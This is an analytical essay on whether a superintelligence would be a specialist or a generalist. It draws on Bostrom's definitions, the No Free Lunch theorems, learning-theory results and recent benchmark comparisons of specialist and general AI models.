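# Would a superintelligence be a specialist or a generalist?

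## The question and the distinctions it needs

Human experts specialise. A domain is a field of knowledge or action with its own facts and skills, such as contract law or protein chemistry. Each takes a person years to learn, and a working life has room for only a few. Polymaths, people with expertise in many domains, usually have less depth in each because they divide their time among them. A superintelligence would be a mind far beyond the best human minds in virtually all domains. It might learn thousands of times faster than a person and never grow old, so perhaps it would have no reason to specialise. Or perhaps the trade-off between breadth and depth has causes other than short lives, and a superintelligence would also face it, at a larger scale.

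What a specialist gives up depends on the problem. In *Superhumans Live Among Us*, the economist Robin Hanson starts with problems that fall within one recognised specialty, where the specialist is the right person to hire. Other problems need a short list of specialties. A team with a member from each will usually solve them, but slowly, because people communicate with each other much less efficiently than one person's brain communicates with itself. Problems that nobody knows how to classify are harder. Specialists tend to see when their own tools apply but cannot judge whether somebody else's do, so the team may never include the person it needs. A polymath has a better chance with these problems, provided, as Hanson later added, that the polymath has integrated the different areas, for instance by finding a common representation for them.

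Hanson offers no measurements, and his account of specialists dismissing each other's work is an impression. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a person who wants breadth must spend years learning each domain and then do extra work to fit them together. A longer life or a faster brain would clearly help with the learning. But the work of fitting domains together can grow faster than the work of learning them, because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of domains. Fifty domains make 1,225 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Most of those pairs surely yield nothing useful, but someone has to check them to find the ones that do.

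Organisations mostly work within this limit. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl gives the example of a car factory. No firm can teach every line worker everything about making the car, so it has to guess which information matters most. Under Kaizen, a system that Japan introduced after the Second World War, workers who received carefully chosen facts about the wider process became better at improving their own step. They were still specialists, but they now knew a little about their neighbours' work.

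Scientific AI is similarly fragmented, although its systems aren't limited by the length of a career. *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) describes a field of models narrowly tailored to one domain or one kind of data. The famous success is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Ho wants a "polymathic" model that would integrate knowledge across the natural sciences. The present fragmentation may be due more to how research groups chose to build their systems than to any disadvantage of breadth, so it is weak evidence that machines must trade depth for breadth as humans do.

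### What counts as a superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Social skills and wisdom count as fields here, as does creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses similar wording. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes for an online reading group, a superintelligence must far outdo human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest".

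In *Superintelligent*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky grades performance in each cognitive domain from subhuman to optimal. He requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman in every domain or, failing that, optimal. Optimal is enough in games like tic-tac-toe, which a careful human already plays perfectly.

"Posthuman mind" is a looser term for any mind, whether descended from humans or built, whose capacities lie far beyond any present human's. In an introduction to transhumanism (the movement for extending human capacities through technology), Bostrom (2003) said posthumans could be synthetic AIs, enhanced uploads (human minds transferred to computers and improved), or biological humans after many augmentations. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, required only one greatly extended capacity, defining a posthuman as a being whose healthspan, cognition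 or emotional capacity greatly exceeds anything a current human could reach without new technology. A person who stayed vigorous for a thousand years with an ordinary brain would therefore be a posthuman, but far from a superintelligence. They would no longer be short of time to learn, but would otherwise learn and forget as humans do now.

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms that superintelligence could take, and they bear on breadth in different ways.

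A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the book's example of a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software. At ten thousand times biological speed, the emulation could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

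Speeds like these would greatly shorten the time a human mind needs to learn many domains. Suppose that mastering one domain takes a person ten years. At ten thousand times the speed, an emulation would master it in just under nine hours, and a thousand domains, one after another, in about a year. This estimate leaves out forgetting and any time spent waiting for the outside world, such as for an experiment to finish. The emulation would live through ten thousand years of study in that one year, and with a human memory it would probably forget most of the early subjects well before the end. Speed alone would therefore not be enough for it to know all thousand domains at once.

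A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", in the words of the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. The nearest existing example is a corporation. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone, provided that the work splits into many pieces that people can do in parallel. Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group. In 1998 he had ruled out companies and the scientific community altogether, because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

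The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as a mind that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual analogy is that it would differ from humans as humans differ from other animals. *Superintelligence 5*, a later set of notes from the same reading group, describes it as able to do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being better or faster at the tasks they can do. This description is hard to reconcile with the general definition of superintelligence, which requires exceeding humans in virtually all domains. A mind that could do something no human can in one field, but only matched people at law, medicine and engineering, would not meet that requirement.

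The three forms differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, meaning the tasks each already does well. They have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others.

The definition of a superintelligence doesn't settle whether it would divide up its work. The definition requires superiority across domains, so "superintelligences are generalists" is true by definition, just as "bachelors are unmarried" is. But the superiority is only over humans. A mind that does protein chemistry a thousand times better than the best chemist and contract law twice as well as the best lawyer passes the test in both. Whether it should spend an hour on its own contracts depends on what chemistry it would otherwise do in that hour and on who else could do the legal work, and the definition covers neither.

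The definition also leaves open how a superintelligence works inside. In 1998 Bostrom allowed that it could be an ensemble of networked computers, and each computer could be a narrow specialist. People dispute whether such an ensemble would be one mind or many. Defining a superintelligence doesn't show that one is possible, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts instead that AI will be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others.

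### Three senses of breadth

"Generalist" can refer to a mind's breadth of learning, knowledge, or action. Breadth of learning is the number of domains it could master if it tried. Breadth of knowledge is the number it has already mastered and can readily use. Breadth of action is the number it works in during the same period.

Imagine a mind that could learn any of 1,000 domains, knows 50 of them, and is working in three. It is a specialist in what it does, no broader than a busy human professional. Its knowledge is broader than any person's, though it has yet to learn the other 950 domains. Its capacity to learn is broader still, since it covers all 1,000.

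Being able to learn any of 1,000 domains doesn't mean being able to learn all of them. A gifted eighteen-year-old could also go into almost any field, but choosing one closes off most of the others. Whether the imagined mind faces the same limit depends on how long it takes to add a domain to its 50. If it takes ten years, the mind is in the student's position but starts with more knowledge, whereas if it takes nine hours, lacking the other 950 is only an inconvenience. The figure of 50 is also ambiguous. It could be a ceiling, so that a fifty-first domain would push out an old one, or it could just be as many as the mind has had reason to learn so far.

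The example also exposes a gap in the definition of superintelligence. A human expert in one of the 950 fields might beat this mind on a problem if the mind gets no warning, but might have no chance if it gets a day's notice. So whether the mind exceeds humans in 50 domains or in 1,000 depends on how much notice it gets, which neither Bostrom's definition nor Yudkowsky's grading specifies.

One kind of breadth is not a reliable guide to another. An observer who sees a mind work in only three domains cannot tell whether it knows only those three, or knows fifty and finds these three the most worthwhile. Wide knowledge also does not guarantee wide action, because a mind could know fifty domains and have only enough attention to work in three.

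Suppose one of the three jobs is a dispute over a licence for an engineered protein, and the outcome depends on a point of chemistry. If contract law and protein chemistry are both among the fifty, the mind has a fair chance of seeing the connection unprompted, assuming it has integrated them in Hanson's sense. If chemistry is among the 950, the mind could learn it by the evening, but it would first need some indication that chemistry matters. Being able to learn a field is much less useful than already knowing it when the hard part is noticing that the field is relevant.

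Keeping the senses apart helps with an argument in *Superintelligence 5* about whether one fast mind could replace a group. A group needs tasks that split into parallel parts, has more communication overhead, and cannot make any member as fast as a comparable speed superintelligence. This suggests that the fast mind can do at least as well as the group at any task. *Superintelligence 5* also considers a counterexample, that groups often include people with diverse knowledge and approaches, but replies that a single fast system could take varied approaches at different times.

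The answer is partly right, because a fast mind could take turns among domains very quickly. At ten thousand times human speed, ten minutes of thought take 0.06 seconds, so the mind could give each of fifty domains its ten minutes in a total of three seconds. To anyone watching, it would seem to be working in all fifty at once. But the answer assumes that the mind already knows all fifty domains or can learn them quickly, whereas each of the group's fifty specialists already knows one.

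### Two claims

Two claims compete over what all this means for a very capable mind, and it helps to give them names.

The limit claim is that the number of domains constrains even a very intelligent mind. Learning, retaining and working in each domain takes some time, memory, attention or contact with the world. Greater intelligence reduces these requirements but doesn't eliminate them. A finite mind has finite resources, so past some number of domains it has to choose. As stated, the claim is hard to deny but might be of no interest, since a mind with room for a million domains would never reach its limit in a world with a thousand. The claim matters only if the limit is lower than the number of domains worth mastering, and that number could grow, because more capable minds would presumably open up new fields. A stronger version holds that generality itself is the difficulty. *The metaphor/myth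 of general intelligence* raises the possibility that a mind with high performance across many domains is very hard to produce, and that generalists fall far behind specialists.

The access claim is that other minds and stored knowledge remove most of the limit, so it hardly matters what a mind has learned for itself as long as it can look things up or ask. The philosopher David Pearce gives an especially confident version in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, where he imagines enhanced humans whose brains contain web-enabled chips running narrow digital superintelligence, giving them access to "seemingly limitless formal knowledge". Bostrom suggested in 2003 that posthuman minds might share memories and experiences directly, and that the boundaries between them might be less sharp than those between people. If that happened, there would be less difference between consulting a chemist and being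 one.

These are speculations about technology that does not exist, and Bostrom warned in the same text that speculation about the detailed features of posthumans is likely to fail. Pearce's wording covers only formal knowledge, which is the part of a domain that people can write down. A domain as defined here also includes skills and the judgement an expert uses to decide which formula applies.

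Both claims could be true. A mind might be unable to hold more than fifty of a thousand domains and lose little by it, because it can ask about the other 950. Access would then replace breadth of knowledge. It would do less to replace breadth of action, since using borrowed chemistry still takes somebody's attention. The real disagreement is over how much a mind must itself know before it can make good use of outside expertise. Hanson's unclassifiable problems are hard for the access claim to handle, because a mind cannot ask for a kind of expertise that it does not know it is missing.

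## Can any mind be general, and does generality cost performance?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that no mind can be fully general. They also argue that a broad mind will do worse in each domain than a narrower one built with the same resources.

Their case has five premises:

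- Humans only seem general, because evolution fitted them to a narrow set of tasks.
- By the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning method is best on every problem.
- A mind has finite resources, and each task gets less as the number of tasks grows.
- Training one system on many tasks can make it worse at some of them.
- AI has done best when its builders aimed at a single task, as with the protein-folding system AlphaFold.

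They conclude that AI research should stop aiming at general intelligence and aim at systems that specialise quickly.

### Are humans general?

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, people call humans general because an educated adult can plan, walk, handle objects and reason abstractly, and because humanity as a whole can train somebody for almost any job, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, because the list of tasks comes from what humans already do. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. It is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

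The example is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks, because it concerns how well humans play, not how many things they can learn. A mind could be mediocre at everything and still be perfectly general. An uneven profile of abilities would be better evidence, and humans have one. Walking is easy for people and hard for machines, while chess is the other way round, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox.

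LeCun had already made the chess argument on a podcast, which led to a public dispute in December 2025 with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men. LeCun said humans play chess badly because they lack the memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models both come close to this. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747.

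Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they are not confusing the two, since humans have neither. They doubt that a brain approximates a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory). Even if it does, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Any physical mind, including any superintelligence and any specialist, can cover only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, there are 2^(2^50) rules that take 50 yes-or-no facts and return a yes or a no. Since 2^50 is slightly more than 10^15, a memory of 10^15 bits has too few states to give each rule its own. A memory a million times larger would have too few states for the rules that take 70 facts. If "general" means covering all possible problems, then no mind is general, and the word doesn't distinguish broad minds from narrow ones.

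Hassabis's sense of "general", by contrast, is too easy to satisfy, because even very simple machines can compute anything computable given unlimited time and memory. His example of the 747 is also the work of thousands of people, so it is better evidence about civilisation than about one brain. Both sides agree that finite minds specialise somewhat, but their dispute doesn't settle how much.

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined "universal intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To measure it, they proposed multiplying the reward V(μ) that the agent can expect to earn in each computable environment μ by 2^(−K(μ)), then adding up the results. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment whose shortest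 program is ten bits longer therefore counts about a thousandth as much.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible because no finite agent can be strong in every computable environment. This objection seems mistaken, because the definition grades agents on a scale and doesn't require them to be strong everywhere. Simple environments get most of the weight, so an agent can score well while failing in nearly all the complicated ones. A more serious problem is that no program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate the score exactly.

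### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

The mathematical support for specialisation comes from two "no free lunch" theorems. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) attributes the one for supervised learning to David Wolpert, who proved it in 1996, and the one for optimisation to Wolpert and William Macready, who proved it in 1997.

The learning version of the theorem concerns all the functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values. A learner sees a function's values at some of the points and predicts its values at the others. Every learner has the same average error on the unseen points across all the functions, if each function counts equally.

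The optimisation version concerns search rules, which evaluate a function at one point after another without repeating any. For any sequence of values, every rule produces that sequence on the same number of functions. Every rule therefore has the same average score across all functions, on any measure of success that depends only on the values found.

The learning version is easy to check by hand with three points and the values 0 and 1, because there are only eight functions. Suppose a learner sees f(1) and f(2) and has to predict f(3). The table compares three ways to make that prediction.

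| f(1) | f(2) | f(3) | Repeat f(2) | Reverse f(2) | Always say 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong |

Each method is right four times out of eight. No other method could do better, because the functions come in pairs that agree on points 1 and 2 but differ on point 3. Any prediction for point 3 is right for one function in the pair and wrong for the other.

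The same eight functions illustrate the search version. Suppose the aim is to find a point with the value 1. Whichever point a rule checks first, four functions have a 1 there. Of the other four, two have a 1 at the next point it checks, one has a 1 only at the last point, and one has no 1 at all.

The results depend on scoring a learner only on points it hasn't seen. If seen points counted, a learner that memorises f(1) and f(2) would beat one that forgets them. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that scoring only unseen points removes this uninteresting difference, just as the ban on revisiting points does for search.

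They also depend on counting every function equally. Suppose instead that constant functions are more common, so that 000 and 111 each turn up 30% of the time and the other six functions share the remaining 40%. "Repeat f(2)" is then right about 73% of the time and "reverse f(2)" about 27%. One learner can be much better than another when some functions are likelier than others.

The real world is very different from one in which all functions are equally likely. Of all possible black-and-white pictures with 10,000 pixels, fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the plain list of pixels, because there are too few short descriptions. Nearly all the possible pictures are noise, whereas photographs and diagrams compress very well. Averaging over all functions therefore mostly measures performance on noise, which nobody can predict.

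Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, argue that the theorem may not restrict machine learning in practice, because the problems people care about share a great deal of structure and neural networks are well suited to it. They also point to theoretical "universal learners", which prefer the simplest explanation of the data. This preference is enough for learning in any subject where the data have low Kolmogorov complexity.

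*The frame problem in quantitative practice* accepts that the theorems lose their force under reasonable assumptions, but argues that those assumptions need justifying and that any procedure for choosing them embodies a choice of its own. The philosopher David Hume made the same point about the belief that the future will resemble the past. This is surely right, and it would hold for a superintelligence too. But the assumption that the world has simple regularities isn't specific to proteins or contracts. The theorems require a successful learner to favour some worlds over others, but not to favour one domain within this world.

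### Finite resources, negative transfer and AlphaFold

Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument about energy, which they describe as the same theorem in other words. If a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set will do better. This is a separate argument, and a better one, because it doesn't require averaging over imaginary worlds.

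Two things weaken this argument. The number of domains in the world is large but finite, and a superintelligence only has to beat humans in them, so a thousandth of a very large budget might be enough. Domains also overlap. Suppose that 500 units of learning (language, logic, statistics) serve every domain and that each domain needs another 10 of its own. A budget of 1,000 units is then enough for one generalist in 50 domains. Separate specialists would need 510 units each, so the same budget would be enough for only one, with 490 units left over. The argument still holds if that specialist could keep improving by spending the 490 units on its own domain, because it would then beat the generalist there.

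Even simple kinds of planning problem quickly become intractable in the worst case, and Goldfeder and colleagues point out that a specialist can avoid the worst cases by restricting the situations it has to handle. But a generalist could use the same shortcuts whenever it recognised a problem of the restricted kind. Recognising the problem might take little computation, or it might take most of the computation needed.

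Training a system on one task can also worsen its performance on another, which is called negative transfer. It happens when the system has too little capacity for both tasks, or when adjustments that improve one make the other worse. *KALAVAI* (2026) took copies of a small language model and trained each further on one of three domains. Each copy improved in its own domain and became worse than the original model in the other two. This is evidence of forgetting under narrow training, but it doesn't establish that training on all three domains together would be worse than training on one. *KALAVAI* suggests that joint training is worse for a larger model, but the scores are too close to rank, at 49.3% for joint training and 49.1% to 49.6% for the specialists.

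A common remedy for negative transfer is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each input to a few of its many internal parts. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that even apparently general models work best through internal specialisation. They may be right, but if a broad system can stop its skills from interfering by keeping them in separate parts, negative transfer is a reason to build it that way rather than to make it narrow.

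Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their chief example of what specialisation achieves. Its makers designed its architecture and training for predicting protein structure, and it set a new standard of accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would not match it at proteins, unless that AI specialised internally. They accept that builders will need to know less about proteins as computing power grows, but they think a system will still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaFold proves that a specialist can be superb, but to show that breadth would have made it worse, someone would have to train a broader system on the same data with comparable resources.

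They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the goal. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, since a checklist of skills would never end. Despite the paper's title, such a system would be extremely general in what it could learn, and a specialist only in what it knew at any given time.

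SAI also creates a problem for their use of the No Free Lunch theorem. The theorem is about learners, so if it made general performance infeasible, it would make general adaptability infeasible too. They avoid this by limiting SAI to tasks that humans can do or that have utility, and they leave "utility" undefined. But people who believe in general intelligence can limit their claim to the same tasks, and most do.

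### Relying on many advisers

A result from learning theory suggests that, in one respect, breadth can require little sacrifice in performance. Suppose a mind has N advisers, which could be people, programs or its own rival methods. In each of T rounds, every adviser recommends an action, and afterwards each recommendation turns out to have a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible). The mind doesn't know in advance which adviser is best.

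The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, starts by giving every adviser a weight of 1. In each round the mind picks an adviser at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its recommendation. It then multiplies every adviser's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that adviser's loss in the round and η is a fixed learning rate, so bad advisers soon have almost no weight.

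The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. If the best adviser's losses add up to B, the final total weight is at least e^(−ηB), because it includes that adviser's weight. In each round, the logarithm of the total weight falls by at least η times Hedge's expected loss in that round, minus η²/8. Together, these bounds imply that Hedge's expected total loss exceeds B by at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) minimizes this bound, giving √((T/2) ln N).

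For 10,000 rounds and a thousand advisers, the bound is about 186, or less than 0.02 per round. For a million advisers, it is about 263. The bound holds for any sequence of losses, even one an adversary chose.

Hedge does not conflict with the No Free Lunch theorem, because it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best adviser. If all the advisers are useless, Hedge is too. When every function is equally likely, no adviser does better than random guessing, so choosing among them gains nothing.

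The guarantee also compares Hedge with a single adviser for the whole period, but in a broad job the best adviser changes with the subject. A mind that can tell which domain it is in could run Hedge separately in each. With K domains of equal length, the bound grows by a factor of √K. For 100 domains, a thousand advisers and the same 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,858, or 0.19 per round. Breadth weakens the guarantee here because the mind has only 100 rounds in each domain to learn which advisers to trust.

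The more serious drawback is the amount of computation Hedge needs. A mind using it doesn't have to know in advance which adviser is best, but it does have to run and score every adviser in every round, including those it almost never follows. Going from a thousand advisers to a million raises the bound by only 41%, while the number of runs rises from 10 million to 10 billion.

### When one model can match every specialist

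*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves a theorem about the opposite case, in which a generalist loses nothing. It treats a language model as a way of sorting states of the world into classes. The model gives the same predictions for every state in a class.

A model can merge two possible states of the world without losing accuracy if the difference between them never affects what it predicts. Suppose two states differ only in whether somebody signed a licence in March or in April. A model that predicts texts about protein chemistry can merge them, but one that predicts legal texts would lose accuracy by doing so, because the date changes what a court is likely to say.

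The theorem gives the exact lowest loss a model can reach in predicting the next word, given how it sorts states. This loss is H(Y | C, W) plus an excess. H(Y | C, W) is the uncertainty about the next word Y that remains even given the preceding text C and the true state W. The excess measures how much the correct predictions differ between states that the model merges. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the model merges only states that its training texts never distinguish.

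If one model trains on several tasks with equal weight on each, then for a given way of sorting states, its excess on the mixture is the average of its excesses on the separate tasks. None of these can be negative, so if the average is zero, each one is zero and the generalist matches the best possible specialist on every task. A specialist that merges two states which another task distinguishes must have a positive excess on that other task.

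The conditions are demanding. One is that the excess on the mixture must be exactly zero. With 1,000 tasks, an average excess of 0.001 bits per word could come entirely from one task with an excess of one bit per word. On that task, the model would typically give the correct word half the probability it should.

A generalist's performance also depends on its capacity. Adding tasks can force a model to separate states that it used to merge, but any states it already had to separate must stay separate, so the number of distinctions it needs never falls. If no model of the available kind can hold all of these distinctions, the excess cannot be zero.

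Dalla Riva also works out that a model penalized for complexity first drops the distinctions that improve prediction least relative to the complexity they add. A distinction that is vital in one rare domain adds little to average performance over a thousand domains, so a generalist may drop it while a specialist in that domain would keep it. This provides a mechanism for a version of the limit claim.

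The theorem also requires the model to use the same weights (its learned internal settings) for every task, so it doesn't cover a model retrained separately for each one. A fixed mixture of experts still qualifies, because it chooses its parts from the input alone. So a system that Goldfeder and colleagues would call internally specialised can be a generalist in Dalla Riva's sense. Even a model that keeps the right states apart may fail to use the difference when it answers. Dalla Riva treats this as a separate source of error, called the decoding gap.

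The theorem describes an ideal predictor and does not guarantee that training will produce one. Dalla Riva's experiments use very small models. One set, trained on English, French and German texts, did worse on Italian and Finnish and worse still on the undeciphered Voynich manuscript. This fits the prediction that models fail on distinctions missing from their training, but it doesn't test a generalist against specialists. For large models, the claim that generalists can match specialists remains a prediction.

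### Specialist and general AI models compared

Many comparisons of specialists and generalists exist, but few are well controlled. Ideally, the two would have the same size, age and starting point, and differ only in breadth. The closest approach is to train a general model further on one field (fine-tuning) and compare it with a version that did not get the extra training.

In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, a study of 23 models, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B, a general model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, with two specialists built on the same base, one for cosmology and one for chemistry. On a set of 15,500 questions, mostly scientific, the ordinary Llama did better in every scientific field, and its lead was largest in physics and chemistry. The specialists answered some questions that it missed, but these were spread about evenly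 over the fields, so a model's label was a poor guide to what it was good at, at least in this sample.

Fine-tuning has worked as intended elsewhere. In *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (2026), a fitness model with 8 billion parameters scored 78.5 on a certification exam for strength coaches, while Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, scored 69.6. Size also mattered, as a fitness model half as large scored only 65.2 on that exam, though it narrowly beat Qwen3-8B on a second one.

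Medicine has the most comparisons between specialised and general models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that two medical models outperformed their base models by about 17% and 20%, yet an untuned Qwen3-8B had the highest average of all. In *Medmarks* (2026), a newer general model narrowly overtook one medical model on the main set of tasks, by 0.559 to 0.552, but the medical model kept its lead on open-ended tasks, by 0.476 to 0.413. Specialising helped these models, but starting with a better general model could help as much.

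Most of these specialists are also broad, because they began as general models trained on text about every subject and were specialized afterwards. Their wins are evidence for specializing a model that already has broad knowledge, rather than for training one on a single subject from the start.

The largest general models usually beat specialists by a wider margin. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on medical cases, and GPT-5.2, a general model from OpenAI, scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. Small medical models did well for their size. One with 27 billion parameters scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model. On the experimental-science questions in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science models averaged 25.0%. As the study notes, the models also differed in size and training, so the gap cannot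 be attributed to specialisation alone.

In education, general models overtook two specialists within months of the specialists' release, through routine updates. *ELBench* (2026) suggests this happened because much of what a specialist would learn about teaching is public and is probably already in a general model's training data.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a very large general science model that learned from the same biological dataset as a specialist called Biology-Instruction, except that the dataset's wording was made more fluent. The general model scored 78.1 against the specialist's 2.6 on predicting protein fluorescence, and 72.7 against 19.8 on classifying enzyme function. The AlphaFold argument lacks this kind of comparison on nearly the same data. But the general model was also much larger, and a narrow model of that size might have done as well or better.

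Specialists still outperform generalists in some areas, including those where the data look unlike anything in general training. *Borrowed Models & Synthetic Pre-Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained on about 2 million medical ultrasound images beat one trained on over 140 million ordinary images. Other work on medical imaging suggests that this advantage appears only when the specialist's training data closely match the task.

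Doctors have also preferred a specialist AI tool. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practising US physicians compared answers to real clinical questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote them. They rated OE, a clinical tool, above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for accuracy, usefulness, completeness, sourcing and ease of checking. But an earlier study found general tools ahead of OE on several clinical measures, so the matter is not settled. OE also scored higher partly for its sources, so some of its advantage may come from what it can look up rather than from a narrower model.

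Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, combined general language models with specialist medical ones, and the combination beat either kind alone on three clinical tasks. The specialists helped most with analysing particular kinds of medical data. Marjanović and colleagues, however, found that pools of different models usually did worse than their best single member. Their pools answered written questions and consisted almost entirely of general models, so a specialist had less to add.

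On this evidence, extra training in a domain usually helps a model of a given size, but often less than moving to a larger or newer general model would. Specialists compete best when they have been trained on data that the generalists lack. Because that advantage comes from information, a generalist could in principle remove it by getting the same data. None of these studies compared a specialist and a generalist with equal and very large budgets, which is the comparison that matters most for a superintelligence.

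### Intelligence without a single scale

All these comparisons cover one task at a time. Calling one mind more intelligent than another overall requires combining results across tasks, and several writers doubt there is a right way to do that.

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but nobody can say where this places squirrels on a single scale of intelligence. Kelly adds that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so specialised agents will outperform a "do everything" mind. He compares minds with physical machines, which as a class outdo humans at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

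The claim about dimensions doesn't establish the claim about trade-offs. A trade-off limits what a mind can do with a fixed amount of resources, but a mind with far more resources could still be ahead in every dimension, just as a modern phone is a better calculator, clock and map than the separate devices people once carried.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel develop the point about dimensions without relying on trade-offs. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and as more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But there are vastly many of both, with no natural list of them and no correct way to weight them. One model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable model could give it a very different number. Legg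 and Hutter's formula weights environments by simplicity, but by this argument that is only one choice among many.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one, even within a single domain. An image classifier may recognise objects under a wide range of conditions and then fail when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the system understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ test score is not evidence of broad ability in a machine, even if it is in a person.

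A superintelligence that is better than humans at every task comes out ahead however one weights the tasks, so recognizing it doesn't require a single scale. But Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in "virtually" all domains, which allows a superintelligence to fall short of humans in a few. The number of exceptions depends on how one divides up the domains. A mind that is superb at science but clumsy with its hands has one exception if all manual skills count as a single domain, and many if carpentry, surgery and cooking count separately.

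## What limits the number of domains a mind can master

Human inventors became more specialised in the late twentieth century. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that this happened because each generation of inventors has more to learn than the last before it can add anything new. Inventors can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues. Jones uses the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped to develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world who did, so he joined them.

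Jones tested the idea on 2.9 million US patents granted between 1963 and 1999. By matching names and postcodes with public records, he found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors, a quarter of those he looked up and not a random sample. He found three trends:

- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, and it rose in all 36 technical categories.
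- The age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, among people who got their first patent between 25 and 35.
- The chance that a lone inventor switched fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade.

Jones also compared fields, estimating how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Where more knowledge lay behind a patent, teams were larger and lone inventors switched fields less. Yet the average age at first patent was about 29 in nearly every category, from furniture to nuclear technology. That uniformity may come partly from looking only at people aged 25 to 35. Jones's explanation is that few people would choose a field that took many extra years to learn and paid no better, so people study for about as long in every field and learn a smaller part of those with more to learn.

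If Jones is right, the number of years worth spending on study partly limits human breadth. In his model, the only reason to discount future income is the chance of dying, so a mind that did not age would have good reason to study longer. The model also assumes that people cannot transfer their knowledge directly to one another, which would be false of a mind that can copy itself.

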